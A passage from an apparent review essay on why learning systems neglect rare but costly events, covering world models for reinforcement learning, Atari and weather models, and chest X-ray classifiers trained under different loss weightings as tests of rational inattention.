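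With 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated heatwaves that occur only once in 50,000 years in PlaSim. The same number of ordinary simulations gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur at least once every 50 years or so. When Lancelin and colleagues ran the AI model alone 50,000 times, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. An AI model can therefore be unreliable about how often extremes happen and still be good at identifying which situations are heading towards one.

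Researchers could also add storms from physics-based simulations to the training data of AI models, as Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss can help a model learn from the examples it has, but it can't make up for kinds of storms that are missing from the data. Sun and colleagues caution that researchers still have to work out how to insert artificial storms into realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

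## World models trained for choosing actions

AI weather models produce forecasts that people use to decide, for example, whether to evacuate a town. A reinforcement-learning agent instead chooses its own actions and learns from rewards which ones work best. Some of these agents use a world model's predictions to plan, or practise inside the model as if it were the real environment.

Developers often train a world model by reconstruction, penalising every difference between the predicted image and the real one. They can instead train it to predict only rewards and other quantities that affect the value of actions. The second method accounts for the stakes, which plain log loss leaves out, provided the rewards reflect them.

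Reconstruction gives an object weight according to its size. Researchers often shrink frames from the Atari games they use as tests to 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all. If a model leaves out a white object of four pixels on a black background, which might be the ball that decides the game, the squared error is the same as if it misjudged the brightness of all the other pixels by about 3% of the full range. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that agents do substantially worse when the relevant objects are small or the scene is cluttered, because reconstruction rewards the model for preserving everything in view.

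A world model trained with a value-based objective, by contrast, can keep a four-pixel ball and discard a detailed background, but it can also discard a hazard that has never affected the agent's rewards.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what a value-based model has to get right. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state a number, such as the total reward the agent can expect from there. Planning repeatedly updates these numbers with the Bellman operator,

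T_π v(s) = E[r(s,a) + γ·v(s′)],

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is the weight on the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets, in every state.

The model doesn't have to predict the next state correctly, as long as the average value of the states it predicts is correct. Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer acceptable models, and when the sets include all of them, only a perfect model remains. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. If a model has to predict the correct average for 50 independent value functions under all four actions, up to 20,000 degrees of freedom remain.

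Grimm and colleagues compared this objective with maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising log loss on the next state. They limited the models' capacity and tested them on two small grid worlds and on balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. These models still had to be accurate for every action, because the set of policies included one for each action. They saved capacity because they had to be accurate for only some value functions.

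### A cliff that no policy approaches

Restricting the set of policies can remove a catastrophe from the model. Suppose a robot has to walk along a U-shaped corridor of 20 squares and receives a reward of −1 at each time step. If it steps left at square 5, it falls off a cliff between the two arms of the U, which gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the run. The policies under consideration only step forward or wait, so none of them makes the robot fall.

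Ignoring discounting, the update at square 5 is

P(forward)·[−1 + v(6)] + P(wait)·[−1 + v(5)] + P(left)·(−1,000).

Every policy in the set has P(left) = 0, so the last term is zero. Each policy therefore has the same value in a model without the cliff as in the real world, and no penalty for falling, however large, would justify storing the cliff.

The model can predict anything for the left step. The simplest prediction might be that the floor continues and the robot reaches square 16 on the other arm. If the agent later starts considering left steps, this model predicts that it can finish in 5 turns instead of 15. The agent would then choose the shortcut and fall.

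A model trained on reconstruction would probably handle this case better. If the cliff edge is visible from the corridor, the model has to store what it looks like, whatever the robot plans to do. The model still might not predict the fall, since its training data would contain no falls.

### A small chance of slipping

Now suppose the robot sometimes slips to the left when it steps forward at square 5. If it slips with probability ε and a fall reduces its reward by L, a model that leaves out the cliff overestimates the value of walking on by about εL. The robot can also hold a rail, which prevents a slip but reduces its reward by 2.

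| Chance of slipping | Cost of a fall | Expected loss from slipping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any amount | 0 | Walk on |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | Walk on |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | Hold the rail |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Walk on |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Hold the rail |

As with the dam operator, only the product of probability and stakes matters. If the model's value estimates are allowed to be off by up to 0.1, the model can omit the cliff in the second row of the table but not in the last three.

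A less demanding objective would require only that the robot choose the right action. Walsh proves that the simplest compression that never changes a decision merges two situations exactly when the same action is right in both. By that standard, the cliff matters only when εL exceeds 2, the penalty for holding the rail.

A model with accurate values may not contain a cliff. It could add a penalty of about 0.01 to the forward step at square 5 and predict that the robot always arrives safely. If the agent considers only one value function, the right penalty makes the update exact. The model would then include the average loss from the danger but no detail about the fall, and it would not show that deliberately stepping left is dangerous.

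### Choosing which simplified world to learn

So far, somebody else has decided how much the model may leave out. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, let an agent choose a simplified world for itself, using rate–distortion theory. The agent is uncertain about the true world M*, and it looks for a simplified world M̃ that solves

minimise I(M*; M̃) subject to E[d(M*, M̃)] ≤ D.

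The distortion d is the largest squared difference between the two worlds' Bellman updates, over all the states, policies and value functions considered. D is the average distortion the agent accepts, given its current beliefs. The agent therefore aims to learn as little as it can about the true world while keeping errors in value acceptable.

Their algorithm, Value-equivalent Sampling for Reinforcement Learning, repeats these steps in every episode, or run through the task:

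1. Find the best compression for the agent's current beliefs.
2. Draw one possible world at random from those beliefs.
3. Use the compression to turn it into a simplified world.
4. Work out the best policy for the simplified world and follow it in the real one.
5. Update the beliefs with what happened.

An older algorithm, posterior sampling, omits the compression and keeps trying to learn the whole world. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the difference with an agent that acts in many small worlds at once, where the rewards in the n-th world are at most 1/n. Posterior sampling tries to learn every one of these worlds, while the new algorithm can ignore the later ones because they hardly affect the total reward.

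They also prove a limit on regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. For an agent that can acquire R units of information, the total regret over K episodes of H steps is at most

√(Γ·K·R) + 2KH·√D(R),

where D(R) is the smallest distortion achievable with R units, and Γ is an assumed upper limit on how much squared regret the agent incurs per unit of information gained. Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode. The part due to learning then shrinks as the agent gains experience, but the part due to simplification never does.

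For example, if each episode has ten steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and Γ = 100, R = 100 and D(R) = 0.0001, the limit after 10,000 episodes is 1.2 per episode, of which 0.2 comes from simplification. After a million episodes the limit is 0.3, and no number of further episodes can bring it below 0.2. More capacity would reduce the part due to simplification but increase the part due to learning, so an agent with few episodes may have a better guarantee if it aims to learn a simpler version of the world.

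In the cliff example, ignoring the left step would add to this agent's distortion, because the proof requires the set of policies to include every deterministic one, and some of those step left. The distortion is also measured at the worst state rather than averaged over the states the agent visits. If the agent assigns probability p to the cliff, and leaving it out would cause an error of size E, the omission adds about pE² to the expected distortion. A hazard that the agent considers 100 times less likely would therefore add the same amount if the error were ten times as large. This gives more weight to extreme stakes than the dam operator's rule does.

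The guarantee is less reassuring for real catastrophes because it covers an agent that starts afresh after every episode, and so can learn about a cliff by falling off it. Arumugam and Van Roy also leave open how to compute the compression in large environments.

Arumugam and colleagues contrast this approach with an older one that limits attention at the moment of action, by restricting how much information about its current state an agent can use to choose. Choosing a simplified world to learn is closer to deciding in advance what to attend to.

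### Planning beyond familiar actions

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a value-based model. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of actions, without reconstructing the board or screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such models evaluate actions that MuZero would not normally take. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

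An agent's model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences of actions that the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents developed later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

These errors limited planning. MuZero normally focuses its search on actions that its current policy favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. They suggest that the guidance also keeps the search within the region where the model is accurate. This guidance would protect the robot from an imaginary shortcut over the cliff as long as its policy kept avoiding left steps.

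This matches the prediction from the cliff example, but it doesn't establish that limited capacity was the cause, because MuZero also had the least data on the actions it rarely took.

### Details a few pixels wide

Reconstruction can lose important details too. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) compared two world models for Atari games. The older one, IRIS, compresses each image into a short list of symbols and predicts the next list. The paper's own model, DIAMOND, generates the next image directly by gradually removing noise from a random image, a method called diffusion.

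In the game Asterix, IRIS turned an enemy into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again within four frames. Only a few pixels changed, but they matter because the player should collect rewards and avoid enemies. In Road Runner, small rewards on the road appeared inconsistently from frame to frame. DIAMOND made none of these errors in the examples compared, and agents trained inside it scored higher than those trained inside IRIS on both games, with 3,699 against 854 on Asterix and 20,673 against 9,614 on Road Runner.

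On Demon Attack, though, agents trained with DIAMOND scored only 288, while those trained with IRIS scored 2,034. DIAMOND has far fewer parameters than IRIS, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the details IRIS lost. The compression into symbols is a more likely cause. A system can therefore have plenty of capacity overall but lose information at a single step.

Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version of DIAMOND on 87 hours of recorded play from the shooting game Counter-Strike. The model let players jump again while in the air, which the real game doesn't allow. The recorded players had rarely tried this, so the model applied what it had learned about ordinary jumps. It was also more likely to go wrong in parts of the map that players seldom visited.

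### Rewards missing from realistic images

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for the moments when newer models go wrong. They had each model imagine 60 steps of an Atari game and compared the result with the real game under the same actions. A separate program read the rewards from the images. Liu and Tang then replaced some imagined frames with real ones and measured how much closer the total reward came to its true value.

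Replacing the frames around rewards and the ends of games removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of frames chosen at random removed 17%, and replacing those with the largest pixel errors removed 15%. The frames around rewards looked slightly more accurate than the rest. On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, DIAMOND's error fell by 69% when Liu and Tang restored an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps.

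A few steps matter most to the error in total reward, as expected, because that error can come only from missing real rewards or predicting false ones. Missed events accounted for most of the error in 33 of the 44 combinations of model and game data, while false or misplaced rewards elsewhere accounted for most of it in only five. The usual measures of image quality did not reveal this.

Training a model to minimise pixel error doesn't always make it miss these events. Liu and Tang trained a simple predictor to minimise squared error on Freeway, and it reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right moment. A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94%, and the same network reproduced 95% when trained to minimise squared error. The design of the network made the difference, and the simple predictor did worse despite receiving almost four times as many training updates.

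### Giving the ball more weight

Changing the weights in the loss tests more directly how the objective matters. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined five agents that play Pong, a table-tennis game with scores from −21 to 21. They stopped updating each agent's world model and trained a new player from scratch inside it. Four of the original agents played very well, but all the new players did badly in the real game. In the games the world models simulated, the ball sometimes disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle.

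Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball contributed too little to the loss. They trained new world models on a fixed set of recorded games, with and without an extra penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball, and again trained players inside them.

| World model | Original agent | New player inside its model | New player, ordinary loss | New player, extra weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
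| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

(The last two columns come from the experiment with recorded games, which used a different training method for the players.)

For four of the five models, the extra weight helped without a larger network, more data or more training updates. So under the original objective, these models had either left some capacity unused or used it on less important parts of the image. As with the storm forecasts, checking whether the rest of the image became slightly worse would help distinguish the two explanations.

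The gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because Lu and colleagues chose the weight for each model by testing three values and keeping the one that scored best. The remaining failures also have other causes. For example, STORM responded poorly to the player's actions, and a clearer ball could not fix that.

One possible reason such poor models produced such good agents is that the original agents kept updating their models with fresh games, so each model had to be accurate only near the agent's current style of play. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the agents continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then did worse, but Simulus did not, so the updating is at most part of the explanation.

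### Deciding what is relevant

Lu and colleagues could add weight to the ball because they knew it mattered. Other methods try to find the relevant parts of an image automatically. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) masks parts of the image in turn and gives more weight to those whose masking changes a controller's action. This avoids using capacity on scenery, but it also gives little weight to any hazard the controller doesn't respond to.

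*StarWM* (2026) reconstructs only the regions that its attention mechanism selects without using rewards. By default, it selects objects that are predictable or that the agent can control. It has more trouble with objects that move passively, such as a ball hanging from a cup, and its 8-by-8 grid can be too coarse for tiny objects. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) drops pixel reconstruction and instead trains the model to retain information that helps identify features of future images. This favours what is predictable, so a danger that appears without warning might still get little capacity.

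### Simulating rare dangers on the road

Developers of self-driving cars are particularly interested in world models because a simulator can produce dangers that test cars rarely meet. Alonso and colleagues point out that a traffic light or a distant pedestrian may be a small part of the image but change what the car should do.

A world model can produce a convincing video of a child running into the road, yet may still misrepresent how the car would brake or skid, or how often such dangers occur on real roads. Liu and Tang cite WorldLens, a benchmark for driving world models, as part of their evidence that the models with the best images don't always work best for a task. To support a claim about safety, a developer would need to compare simulated near-misses with recorded ones, and check whether practice in the simulator reduces collisions in real cases that the model was not trained on.

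## A chest X-ray classifier trained under different penalties

In the Pong experiment, extra weight on the ball improved most of the world models, but the researchers had no theory of how a learner with limited attention should respond to a change in weights. Rational inattention is such a theory, and the chest X-ray experiment in Caplin and colleagues' *Modeling Machine Learning* is the most direct test so far of whether a neural network behaves as the theory predicts.

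### Varying the penalty for missed cases

The network, CheXNeXt, diagnoses diseases from chest X-rays. The data contain 112,120 X-rays, of which 1.3% have the label "pneumonia". Caplin and colleagues trained the network on a weighted version of log loss,

L = −β·y·ln a − (1 − β)·(1 − y)·ln(1 − a),

where y is 1 for an X-ray with pneumonia and 0 for one without, and a is the network's score, between 0 and 1. The weight β sets how much pneumonia cases count. At β = 0.5, both kinds of X-ray count equally. At β = 0.99, a pneumonia case counts 99 times as much as any other, which is close to what CheXNeXt's developers used.

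Caplin and colleagues compared weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Because training is partly random, they trained 480 networks for each weight. They then averaged each X-ray's scores from the 96 networks for which it was test data.

### Three tests

The experiment with 49 or 51 red balls shows how the tests work. Participants' accuracy rose from 67% to 71% when the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 points to 40. Each point gave them a 1% chance of a cash prize.

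The prediction test asks whether a learner could do better by changing its answers, given what it has learned. Let P(a,y) be the share of cases in which the learner answers a and the truth is y. Then for every answer a that it gives and every alternative a′,

Σ_y P(a,y)·L(a,y) ≤ Σ_y P(a,y)·L(a′,y).

People passed this test in the ball experiment. When they answered "49", 49 was the likelier truth.

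The swap test asks whether the learner could do better with what it learned under a different penalty. Let G(m,n) be its average loss under penalty m if it had learned what it learned under penalty n, and then gave the best answers for m. A learner that makes the best use of a fixed capacity must satisfy

G(m,m) ≤ G(m,n)

for every m and n, because anything it learned under n was evidently within its capacity. People failed this test. With the accuracy they reached for 40 points, they would have earned an average of 3.55 points on the 5-point questions, instead of 3.35.

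The cycle test allows for a cost of learning. If what the learner learned under penalty n has a cost K(n), it should have chosen so that G(m,m) + K(m) ≤ G(m,n) + K(n). When these inequalities are added up around a cycle of penalties, the costs cancel. For two penalties, this leaves

G(m,m) + G(n,n) ≤ G(m,n) + G(n,m).

People passed. Swapping would have gained them 0.2 points on each 5-point question but lost them 1.6 on each 40-point question.

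A learner with a fixed capacity has to pass the prediction, cycle and swap tests, while one penalized for the information it uses has to pass only the first two.

### From beliefs to scores

If the network believes that a patient has pneumonia with probability γ, the score that minimises its expected loss is

a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

This multiplies the odds of pneumonia by β/(1 − β). A belief of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. At β = 0.99, the formula multiplies these by 99, which gives odds of 99 to 19 and a score of 0.84.

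| Belief that the patient has pneumonia | Best score at β = 0.7 | Best score at β = 0.9 | Best score at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (the average) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

For the prediction test, Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten groups and compared each group's average score with the share of its patients who had pneumonia. The results were very close to the formula at every weight, so the classifier passed. A single network might have done worse, because earlier research found that individual networks are often overconfident and that averaging many of them reduces the problem.

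The network's scores therefore overstate the danger in the way its penalty rewards. A doctor who read a score of 0.84 as a probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 17.

### What the network learned under each penalty

For the other two tests, Caplin and colleagues used the formula in reverse to recover the network's beliefs from its scores. They then calculated the best scores those beliefs allowed under each of the three penalties. The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100.

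| Penalty used to measure the loss | Learned at β = 0.7 | Learned at β = 0.9 | Learned at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If capacity were fixed, the lowest loss in each row should come from the network trained on that row's penalty. Instead, the lowest loss is always in the first column. The network trained at 0.99 would have had a lower loss under its own penalty if it had learned what the network trained at 0.7 did. It could have done so, since both had the same design and images. The swap test therefore rejects fixed capacity (p = 0.001).

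The network barely passed the cycle test. What it learned under the 0.7 penalty would have lowered its loss under the 0.9 penalty by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵, while the opposite swap would have raised its loss under the 0.7 penalty by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the data, only 53% of the samples passed. They point out that the test was still demanding, because the network would have failed if what it learned had been matched to the three penalties in any other order. The result is compatible with costly learning, but it is much weaker evidence for costly learning than the swap test is against fixed capacity.

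The change in weights may explain why the network learned more at 0.7. Raising β from 0.7 to 0.99 increases the weight on pneumonia cases by less than half, but it cuts the weight on all other X-rays from 0.3 to 0.01. Because those other X-rays make up 98.7% of the data, the average weight per X-ray falls about fourteenfold. A learner penalized for each bit of information it acquires would therefore acquire less.

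However, the effect is small, so the fixed-capacity model's predictions are not far off, even though the model is wrong here. At β = 0.99, a network that used only the overall rate of pneumonia could achieve a loss of 0.0154. The trained network achieved 0.0137, and what it learned at β = 0.7 would have reduced this by only another 0.00005, or about 3% of the existing improvement.

Caplin and colleagues inferred the cost of learning from the network's behaviour rather than measuring it. Their tests allow any cost function, so they can't show whether the cost resembles mutual information or Woodford's measure. The difference matters for rare disasters, because an agent that can direct its attention on the spot notices far rarer ones under mutual information than under Woodford's measure. The experiment also used only one network design, three penalty weights and a single rare class, and did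 not vary the network's size.

### Weighting by harm during training or afterwards

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that weighting training errors by their harm can backfire. A developer might weight errors this way in the hope that the model will give events attention in proportion to the harm they could do, as the dam operator did with floods.

They compared two ways of making one class of image count 99 times as much as the others. One was to put the weights into the training loss. The other was to train on ordinary log loss and adjust the predictions afterwards. If the model gives class y the probability q(y), and class y has weight w(y), the adjusted prediction is

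p(y) = w(y)·q(y) / Σ_z w(z)·q(z).

With two classes, this is the same as the score formula for pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, and two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes. They scaled the weights so that both methods began with the same expected loss, and trained five networks with each method. The table compares the average harm-weighted losses on test images.

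| Class with 99 times the weight | Share of the data | Weighted during training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (an abnormal substance in the lung) | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
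| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower loss in every case, even though the other networks had trained on the loss that the table reports. For pneumonia, it did better in every run and at every stage of training. Weighting all the chest diseases by their rarity, another common practice, was 3.7% worse than adjusting afterwards.

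The benefits for diagnoses were smaller. Autor and colleagues also scored the final classifications, giving more credit for correct answers in the emphasised class. Adjusting after training raised this score by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, but made no difference on average for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The large percentage for cats is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was almost perfect on those images with either method.

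Developers still have reason to account for harm. In the pneumonia case, networks trained without harm weights and left unadjusted did worse on the harm-weighted loss than networks trained with them.

### How weighting can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that a classifier performs together: learning how likely each class is, and choosing a prediction based on what it has learned. Weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can reduce its incentive to learn.

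If a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best score for a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 0.99. More information might change the probability to 40% or 60%, but the best score would barely change, so the information would do little to reduce the loss.

With two classes, their formulas imply a simple rule. Let w₁ be the weight on pneumonia, w₀ the weight on its absence, and q the current belief. A small refinement of that belief lowers the expected loss by

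w₁w₀ / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

times as much as it would without weights. The table uses weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and an average of 1.

| Belief that the patient has pneumonia | Best score with weights | Value of refining the belief, compared with no weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 0.50 | the same |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.18 times |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.04 times |
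| 90% | 0.999 | 0.02 times |

Multiplying both weights by a constant would raise every value in the last column, but Autor and colleagues note that developers would normally offset this by lowering the learning rate to keep training stable.

These reduced incentives correctly reflect the harm. A doctor who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm would treat a patient with a 40% chance of disease the same way as one with a 60% chance. An ideal learner that needed no resources to acquire information would therefore do at least as well when trained on the harm-weighted loss. But if learning takes resources, a weaker incentive means the network learns less. Some of what it fails to learn might also have helped with less obvious cases, since the same image features can matter for both.

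Weighted training could also have done worse because the network responded too strongly to accidental details of the few pneumonia images. About 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and a weight of 99 would give them about 23% of the total weight. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that unweighted training should then also do better without any adjustment to its probabilities, which they did not find. This objection isn't convincing, because unadjusted probabilities ignore the harm of a missed case and would score badly on a harm-weighted loss however much the network had learned. Repeating the comparison with many more pneumonia images could help separate the explanations, because the disadvantage of weighted training should shrink if noise from a few images is the cause.

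### When weighting might still help

In the table, weights increase the value of refining a belief when that belief is below 1%. Autor and colleagues therefore suggest that weighted training might work better when early learning is very easy, so that the network soon reaches extreme probabilities. That could apply to some rare disasters, but pneumonia made up only 0.3% of their training data, and weighted training still did worse.

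Weights could also depend on the situation rather than the outcome. For example, a developer could give every sentence about drug doses ten times the normal weight, whatever dose the sentence gives. The best prediction would stay the same, but every improvement in the model's predictions for those sentences would count ten times as much. Mathematically, this kind of weighting is better for subjects where mistakes are dangerous, but Autor and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

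Adjusting afterwards also requires a probability for each outcome that matters. It can correct a system that estimates a danger reasonably well but gives it too little importance when acting. It can't supply details the model never stored. If a world model of Pong leaves the ball out of its images, no later adjustment will put it back, whereas giving the ball extra weight during training can help.

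The disadvantage of weighting may be negligible in simple problems. In the earlier experiment with two classes, pneumonia or no pneumonia, the effect was tiny. Autor and colleagues suspect that the disadvantage grows with the number of classes.

### The same tests on people

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin and colleagues applied the three tests to data from several perception experiments, in which participants earned more for correct answers to some questions than to others.

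| Task | Prediction test | Swap test | Cycle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of the 100 balls red? | Passed | Rejected | Passed |
| Are three or four of the seven equations correct? | Passed | Not rejected | Passed |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | Passed | Rejected | Failed |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | Passed | Rejected | Passed |
| How large is the angle, from 35 to 55 degrees? | Passed | Not rejected | Failed |

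(The swap results allow for sampling error, while the other two columns are based on the raw averages.)

People responded most strongly to rewards when counting dots. They were right about 24 percentage points more often on the quarter of questions with the highest rewards than on the quarter with the lowest. On the angle task, the best improvement from any swap was only about 2 points. This is probably because careful counting improves the answer, whereas looking at an angle for longer helps very little. On the equations, participants already got more than 80% right at the lower of the two rewards, which left little room for improvement.

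The two failures of the cycle test may be due to chance. On the shapes task, accuracy rose from 63% at the lowest reward to 69% at the second highest, then fell to 68% at the highest. A rationally inattentive learner should not become less accurate when the reward rises, but each participant answered only two questions at the highest reward, and the fall was not statistically significant.

People and the X-ray network therefore gave similar results on several tasks. Both seemed to use their information well, and both learned more when more was at stake. But people's accuracy often changed by several percentage points, while the network's loss changed by less than 1%. The human experiments also isolated the effect of higher stakes by changing the reward for every correct answer by the same factor, whereas the X-ray experiment also changed the ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of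 error. Multiplying both penalty weights by the same constant would be a closer match, if the training method did not cancel out the change.

The angle task also suggests that a neural network that has already extracted almost all the information in an image would appear to have a fixed capacity, whether or not it did, because higher stakes could not improve its answers.

### Other image networks

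Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, ran the prediction and cycle tests on 200 image classifiers of five designs, all trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifiers of each design formed a group and differed in how long they had trained. Every group passed by what the paper calls a large margin.

These results cover more designs than the X-ray experiment, but they are much weaker evidence. Caplin and colleagues knew the penalties because they had chosen them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead looked for any set of goals and learning costs that would make the networks' behaviour optimal. For a group of 20 networks, this gave them 2,020 numbers to adjust.

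With that much freedom, the cycle test is easy to pass. Suppose one network is right on 60% of images and another on 80%. If the analyst assumes that a correct answer is worth 1 to the less accurate network and 2 to the more accurate one, a swap would gain 0.2 and lose 0.4, so the pair passes. If the values were known to be reversed, the pair would fail. More generally, a group of networks passes both tests if each label they give is more likely to be right than any alternative and the analyst assigns higher stakes to the more accurate networks.

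The inferred goals also look unreliable. For one design, VGG16, the simplest set of goals that fitted the data had a value of 171 for correctly identifying a truck and 1.4 for correctly identifying a ship. When the networks were trained with a slightly different schedule for reducing the learning rate, the values were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of both, and the new schedule did not make ships more important. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that many different goals can also explain the same ordinary choices under a budget, so he recommends estimating the whole set of possible goals rather than picking one.

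The fitted model made some useful predictions. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with different amounts of added noise, then used the model to estimate accuracy at noise levels not used to fit it. The largest error for any class was 5.9 percentage points. But a smooth curve through the known accuracies might have done just as well, so this is not strong evidence that the networks were rationally inattentive.

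### Language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) extended the approach to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* and concluded that individual agents meet the conditions for rational inattention. In their design, a language model reads a text and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether a customer understood the proposed solution. A separate component then updates the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

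An agent of this kind should pass the prediction test almost by construction, because its second component does what the test checks for. Jain and Krishnamurthy also ran a more informative test, applying the method to a hate speech detection language model that lacked the extra component. But they again inferred the goals from the model's behaviour, so the result has the same weakness as the one for image networks.

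The paper also compares rational inattention with self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer gives more weight to some words in its input than to others. The resemblance is mostly in the name. Self-attention selects information, but this doesn't show that the selection is the best available or that the model gives up anything to get more information.

More recent work suggests that inferring a language model's goals will remain difficult. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of its options is fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences is not. The swap and cycle tests depend on that strength because they add up gains and losses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

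Testing language models the way Caplin and colleagues tested the X-ray network would be more informative. Researchers could train the same model several times, giving the subjects a different set of known weights each time, then check whether each version would have done better with what another version had learned. Including several rare subjects would also show whether the result for pneumonia holds more widely.

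## Telling rational inattention from other causes of neglect

To attribute a model's neglect to rational inattention, researchers need evidence that the model lacks the capacity to learn everything useful and that it uses its capacity well. Poor knowledge of rare events doesn't confirm either.

Of these cases, the small language models that never learned rare biographies, despite thousands of repetitions, fit both claims best, although forgetting could also explain them. The weather models did poorly on the strongest storms mostly because their training data lacked examples. The transformer that failed at parity needed only more training. The X-ray network behaved roughly as if learning had a cost, but not as if its capacity were fixed.

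Displacement would be better evidence than any of these results. A model with spare capacity can learn more about floods without getting worse at anything else, but a model at full capacity cannot.

### Too few examples

It is hard to check whether models underestimate the probability of rare English sentences, because nobody knows the true probability of any English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a model with the GPT-2 medium architecture on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate every sentence's true probability. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others.

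The new models underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation was inevitable, because the average of log p(model) − log p(true) over sentences from the true language equals the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is below zero for any imperfect model. The link with rarity is more informative, though sentence length may explain part of it, since each extra word makes a sentence less probable and adds its own error.

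Limited capacity is an unlikely cause here. One of the new models had the same design and size as the model that defined the language, so in principle it could have matched that model exactly. Its error on the training sentences, even the rarest, fell to about zero by the fifth pass. GPT-2 medium also did barely better than GPT-2 small. Fresh data reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off during a run of 30 million sentences, so a shortage of examples explains only part of the problem.

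The missing probability had gone to garbled sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced words at random, the model gave the resulting sentences too much probability. It reserved plenty of probability for unlikely sentences overall, but much of that went to garbled ones.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), a newer study of much larger models, points to the same conclusion. It compared how unpredictable models' own text was with the models' log loss on human text. The two should match, but the models' text became less predictable as it got longer. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size reduced the mismatch by only about 11% on encyclopedia articles and stories, and by about half on code.

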